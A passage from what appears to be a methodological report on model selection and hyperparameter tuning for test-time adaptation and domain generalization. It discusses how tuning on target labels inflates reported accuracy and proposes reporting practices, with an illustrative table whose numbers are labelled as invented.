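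The main experiments used batches of ten images, which are especially difficult for methods that estimate the shift from each batch. Jhawar and Wang analyse the problem in a simple case with two equally common classes. The classes' values centre on $-\mu$ and $\mu$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$, and all values shift by $\delta$ in the target data. The source-only model separates the classes at zero, and the adapted model separates them at the average of a batch of $n$ values.

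The batch average contains random error, so adapting to a very small shift does more harm than good. Jhawar and Wang prove that adaptation helps only when the shift is larger than a critical size, which for large batches is approximately

$$\delta_c \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This is the standard error of the batch average. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the critical shift is about 0.7 for a batch of ten and 0.2 for a batch of 128.

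Real TTA methods are more complicated, but larger batches helped them too. When Cygert and colleagues selected TENT's hyperparameters by entropy on CIFAR100-C, accuracy rose with the batch size:

| Images per batch | TENT chosen by entropy | TENT chosen by oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3% | 60.2% |
| 32 | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| 64 | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| 128 | 66.1% | 67.6% |

Selecting by entropy still worked poorly for EATA, which scored 44.5% with batches of 128, compared with 68.2% under oracle selection. The oracle ranking also changed with batch size. AdaContrast ranked first with batches of ten but behind TENT, SAR, EATA and RMT-SF with batches of 128.

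*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) reported more favorable results for TENT, and differences in batch size may help explain why. On CIFAR10-C, a ten-class set of corrupted photographs, TENT performed close to the oracle under every label-free selection rule tested. The results were worse for SHOT on Office-Home, where adaptation damaged the model and the rules failed to select the source-only model even when it was among the candidates.

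### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find that no TTA method is best everywhere, although few isolate the effect of hyperparameters. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 methods on outlining organs, tumours and other structures in seven types of medical image. It used the same network and testing protocol throughout and prohibited leakage of target labels. No family of methods was best on every type of image, and several methods got much worse when the hospital or scanner changed substantially.

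This shows that the choice of method depends on the data, but it doesn't show how much each method depends on its settings. An oracle could also be unreliable in this field because some target datasets are small. The liver benchmark, for example, has only 20 target scans, so one of many configurations could easily score highest by luck.

*The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) finds that most papers on TTA for vision-language models, which relate images to text, copy their baselines' scores from earlier publications, so methods in the same table can differ in their pretrained models, text prompts and evaluation protocols. If the selection rules differ too, the ranking has the same defect as the mixed tables in UDA.

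In experiments by Jhawar and Wang in 2026, the source-only model, which is not adapted at all, was the best of five options in about half of 675 deployments built from CIFAR-100-C and in 46% of 90 built from DomainNet-126. Always choosing it still averaged 5.0 points below the oracle on CIFAR-100-C and 1.9 points below on DomainNet-126.

They also tested *MORPHEUS*, a 2026 selector that uses the source-only model's outputs on unlabelled images to predict which TTA method will work best. Its best version reduced the loss on CIFAR-100-C from 5.0 points to 1.2. On DomainNet-126, a version that used only entropy lost 4.9 points, so a user would have done better by never adapting. Many of these deployments differed only in the order of the images, which *MORPHEUS* ignores, so the test was particularly hard for it. In the randomized deployments, the order-blind selector beat the order-aware one.

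## What should an honest report of results under shift contain?

Researchers have proposed several changes to how papers report results under shift. Each removes a particular distortion, but most either require extra training or data, or lower the headline score.

### Name the selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz want every method to come with its own model selection rule, so that a paper reports the accuracy of the method and rule together, which is also the accuracy a user would get. Without a stated rule, readers may mistake a difference in tuning for a difference between methods.

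The report should describe its selection rule specifically enough for someone else to repeat the choice. "We tuned on a validation set" leaves open whether the images came from the source or the target. The description should state which examples the rule scores, whether it also picks the checkpoint, and how it breaks near-ties. The released code should match the description. Musgrave and colleagues audited UDA papers and found that the code matched in only two of the 11 that named a rule.

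A good training method can get a low score because its model selection rule is poor. Researchers who try five label-free rules and report the one with the best target accuracy are still using target labels. They can avoid this by choosing the rule on other datasets first.

### Give every method the same search

A fair comparison also needs equal tuning and, as in DomainBed, repeated searches, because one method can beat another just by having a luckier search.

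*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) shows how much tuning can add. It reports errors on ImageNet-C relative to an older network's, so lower scores are better. The published score for TENT was 53.5%. Rusak and colleagues kept the same training objective but tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and got 51.6%. Their new method, robust pseudo-labelling, got 50.5%. A table with only the published TENT score and the new method would show a 3.0-point improvement, but 1.9 of those points came from tuning TENT's objective better and letting it adapt for longer.

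Methods given the same number of trials can use very different amounts of computing time. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) measured the time needed to process 10,000 small images. MEMO took 508 seconds and AdaContrast 25, so 20 trials of MEMO take as long as about 400 of AdaContrast. A report should therefore give the computing time as well as the number of configurations, the search ranges and whether intermediate checkpoints counted.

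It should also explain how the researchers set the ranges. Sójka and colleagues disclose that they cut the learning rate of the PETAL baseline to a tenth of its published value because PETAL often performed poorly on long streams. The change probably helped PETAL, but they based it on results from the target.

Most of the added work is the extra training. Once the models are trained, researchers can use subsets of them to estimate how the best score would change with a smaller search.

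### Tune on one shift, then freeze the settings

Rusak and colleagues propose tuning on one kind of shift and testing on others. ImageNet-C has 15 test corruptions and four held-out ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation changes and spatter). They tuned their methods on the four, then kept the same settings for the other 15 and for several further datasets. They did the same for small images with CIFAR10-C. This procedure uses labels, but none from the final target. A real user could do the same by tuning on a public benchmark before deploying the model on unlabelled data.

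The settings chosen on corrupted photographs often worked well on other benchmarks. On ImageNet-R, the error rate of a standard network fell from 63.8% to 54.1%. On ImageNet-D, a benchmark built from DomainNet, these settings worked better than those chosen by leave-one-domain-out validation.

On ImageNet-D's infographics, adaptation raised the error rate of Rusak and colleagues' largest network from 77.9% to 94.3%. They suspect that the network's initial predictions were too poor to learn from, and they accept that their way of selecting settings may not work for every shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly think that an earlier proposal to tune on an external dataset is valid only if the datasets are sufficiently related.

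Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, use a version of this protocol for streams that mix ImageNet-C with images of unknown classes. They tuned the competing methods only on the first combination of dataset and domain and kept those settings for all the others. They fixed the three constants of their own method, TALOR, before it received any target data.

With frozen settings, EATA's accuracy on the known classes was 55.0% when the unknown images showed places but only 17.7% when they showed textures. The source-only model scored 49.8% in both cases. Tuning EATA separately for each stream might have hidden this weakness. An oracle score would show whether any other settings could have prevented the failure.

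The protocol requires an extra labelled dataset, and the results depend on which one the researcher picks. The average should exclude scores on the tuning dataset, because they are oracle results.

### Show label-free and oracle results side by side

Cygert and colleagues set a useful precedent by reporting each method under several label-free selection rules and under the oracle, along with the source-only model and the median configuration. The source-only score shows whether adaptation helped at all. The median shows what a user might get from a typical setting, and the oracle shows how much a better choice from the same pool could add. These scores take little extra work because they come from models the researchers have already run.

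Sójka and colleagues report transferred and oracle tuning together, and one of their comparisons comes out differently under each. They studied TTA methods that use two copies of a model. The student learns from the predictions of the teacher, whose weights slowly follow the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n.$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, the student's mistakes gradually carry over to the teacher. Sójka and colleagues propose setting $\beta$ to 1, which keeps the teacher fixed at the source-only model's weights. They tested this on streams that repeated the target data 20 times.

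They set the learning rate in three ways: using each method's default, tuning it with labels on ImageNet-C and reusing that value everywhere, or tuning it separately on each dataset with the oracle. The next table shows the results for CoTTA, one of the methods they modified. The first three columns of scores cover CIFAR10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126. The last column was calculated for this report and leaves out ImageNet-C.

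| Learning rate | CoTTA, moving teacher | CoTTA, fixed teacher | Fixed teacher's lead | Lead without ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.2% | 50.1% | −1.1 | +4.2 |
| Tuned on ImageNet-C | 40.0% | 46.0% | +6.0 | +13.7 |
| Oracle | 59.5% | 53.1% | −6.4 | −2.7 |

The original CoTTA is better with oracle-selected settings, but the version with a fixed teacher is better with transferred settings, and its lead more than doubles when the dataset used for tuning is excluded. A paper that reported only one of these rows could have recommended either version, depending on which row it was.

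Most of the lead under transferred settings comes from CIFAR10-C, where the original CoTTA's accuracy fell to 11.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. By default, CoTTA uses a different network and optimizer on CIFAR10-C than on ImageNet-C, so a learning rate tuned on ImageNet-C may have been far too high. In a separate test on CIFAR10-C, raising the learning rate to ten times its default also reduced CoTTA's accuracy to about 10%. The transferred result is therefore reasonable evidence that reusing settings across networks is risky, but weaker evidence that a fixed teacher is better in general.

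Comparing results with the source-only score shows how little adaptation helped in this case. On the three datasets not used for tuning, CoTTA with a fixed teacher and transferred settings averaged 49.5%, which is far above the original CoTTA but only 0.4 points above the 49.1% achieved without adaptation.

The result for AdaContrast is more convincing because the fixed teacher helped however the learning rates were chosen. It improved AdaContrast's average by 9.9 points with default learning rates, 2.6 with transferred ones and 2.7 with the oracle.

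A median is harder to interpret because it depends on the search range. On ImageNet-C, the original CoTTA scored 52.8% at its default learning rate, 4.1% at ten times that rate and 0.1% at 50 times. With the fixed teacher, it scored 35.4%, 25.7% and 17.3%. The median score across these three rates is more than 21 points higher with the fixed teacher, but the original might have the higher median over a range of lower rates. Readers therefore need to see the range with the median.

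### Use one configuration for several targets

Yu and colleagues recommend testing every trained model on several target domains, which reduced the oracle's advantage in their experiments.

The results of Sójka and colleagues show a similar effect in TTA. At every update, CoTTA resets a share of the student's weights, chosen at random, to their original values. With the default share, it averaged 51.2% on the four datasets. Choosing the best share separately for each dataset raised the average to 58.1%, but the best single share for all four gave only 53.0%. Oracle tuning therefore gained 1.8 points over the default when limited to one share, compared with 6.9 when the share could vary by dataset.

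In domain generalization, this proposal leaves less data for training. A benchmark with six domains can use three as sources and three as targets, but PACS has only four, so testing on two would leave two for training. A single configuration is also the wrong test for a team that needs a model for one known target and can tune it separately.

### Count the target labels, and say how they were used

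A report should state how many target labels the researchers used and for what. The number should include labels used to choose a checkpoint, a search range or a selection rule, since each of these choices can affect the result.

Pretraining can also bring in similar information. Yu and colleagues took a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and trained it on Office-Home. Training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on the target domains, compared with 65.5% for training the whole network, so much of the accuracy seems to have come from pretraining rather than from learning across the source domains. After one form of pretraining on unlabelled images, training only the last layer gave 43.4% and training the whole network gave 57.3%. Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels, or not pretraining at all, when comparing domain generalization methods, although this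 makes the tested models less accurate and less like those that people deploy.

Researchers disagree about what to do with a small number of target labels. Musgrave and colleagues argue that anyone who has them should train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. But Cygert and colleagues found that selecting models with 100 labels was most reliable, and Salvador and colleagues also got good results with 100. Both groups compared selecting with labels to selecting without them, rather than to training on the same labels, so their results don't show whether the labels would be better used for training.

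The best use of labels probably depends on how many there are. Suppose two configurations have true accuracies of 70% and 60%, and their errors are independent. A sample of 100 labelled images would identify the better one about 93% of the time. If the accuracies were 70% and 69%, this would fall to about 56%, and even 1,000 labels would raise it to only 69%. Separating two good configurations therefore takes many labels and improves accuracy only slightly.

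Training on 100 labels may not help much when there are many classes. Office-Home has 65, so 100 labels cover fewer than two images per class on average. With enough labels, training should do better than selection, because it can produce a better model than any in the pool, while selection is limited to the pool's best. In the experiments of Cygert and colleagues, selection with 100 labels already came close to the oracle, so using more labels for selection could have added little.

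To find out which use is better for a given budget, researchers could

1. draw that number of target images at random, label them and set aside a large separate target test set;
2. use all the labels to select among models trained without them;
3. use all the labels for training, with hyperparameters chosen by a label-free rule;
4. use half the labels for training and half for selection;
5. give all three approaches the same computing time and compare them on the test set;
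6. repeat the comparison with new random draws and with other budgets, such as 20, 100, 500 and 2,000 labels.

The answer would apply only to similar datasets and methods, but it would show roughly when training on the labels becomes more useful than selecting models with them. The comparison should also include ordinary fine-tuning of the source-only model on the same labels. If fine-tuning performs better, a team with labels doesn't need the adaptation method.

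### Is openly tuning on the test set acceptable?

Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to treat openly reported test-set tuning as normal, and they point out that such tuning is already common. This is partly because some benchmarks keep their official test labels secret, so researchers tune and report on the same public validation set. For example, the official PyTorch code for training on ImageNet checks accuracy on the validation images after every pass and keeps the best checkpoint, and papers often use those same images as the test set. Researchers who regard the practice as shameful have a reason to hide it.

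Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask for disclosure, but they don't accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods. The two positions concern different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The argument of Fregonara and colleagues holds when the validation and test data come from the same distribution. A user would then have labelled data suitable for tuning, so using the test labels adds only luck, which had little effect in their experiments and hardly changed the rankings. The argument also requires researchers to tune all the compared models in the same way, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that search methods which use earlier scores to choose the next setting could overfit more than their random searches did. Disclosure alone is not enough, because a result can be meaningless even if a paper explains how it was obtained. For example, they reached accuracies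 of 98.9% to 100% by training and tuning models directly on the test data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are right when the data have shifted and the user will have no target labels. Oracle selection then uses information the user lacks, and some methods benefit from it far more than others, as IRM did on Colored MNIST. Giving every method the same access to target labels doesn't correct this, and neither does disclosing that access.

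A sensible policy is to allow oracle results if they are disclosed, but to rank methods by their scores when models are selected without target labels if users would have none. If users would have some, methods should be ranked by their accuracy when that number of labels is used for selection or training, measured on separate target examples.

### A reporting table to copy

The two tables below combine these proposals. **All the entries and numbers are invented.** The first records the procedure:

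| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Source and targets | Photographs; drawings and paintings, with one configuration for both |
| Pretraining | ImageNet photographs, without labels |
| Search | 20 random settings per method, final checkpoints only |
| Search ranges | Taken from each method's original paper and not changed |
| Computing time | 40 hours for the baseline, 45 for P, 42 for Q and 60 for R |
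| Label-free rule | Accuracy on held-out photographs, chosen before testing |
| Tuning dataset for frozen settings | Corrupted photographs, excluded from the results |
| Target examples | 2,000 for oracle selection and 5,000 others for reported accuracy |
| Repetitions | Three complete searches; standard errors of about 0.5 points |

The second gives the average target accuracy of the source-only model, an established baseline and three new methods, P, Q and R:

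| How the configuration was chosen (invented results) | Target labels used to choose | Source-only | Baseline | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median configuration | 0 | 60% | 64% | 68% | 64% | 57% |
| Source validation | 0 | 60% | 66% | 70% | 66% | 61% |
| Frozen from another dataset | 0 | 60% | 65% | 69% | 65% | 56% |
| 100 target labels | 100 | 60% | 67% | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| Oracle | 2,000 | 60% | 68% | 72% | 68% | 73% |

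P beats the baseline by 4 points in every row, so its advantage on these targets doesn't depend on how the researchers chose its settings.

Q is no better than the baseline, since the two have the same score in every row. But if a paper compared Q under the oracle (68%) with the baseline at a typical setting (64%), Q would also appear to lead by 4 points, entirely because of better tuning.

R has the highest oracle score, although its 1-point lead over P is too small to be reliable given these standard errors. Without target labels, R does worse than the baseline in every row, and with frozen settings it does worse than no adaptation. A team that can label 100 drawings and paintings might reasonably choose R or P, but a team with no labels should choose P.
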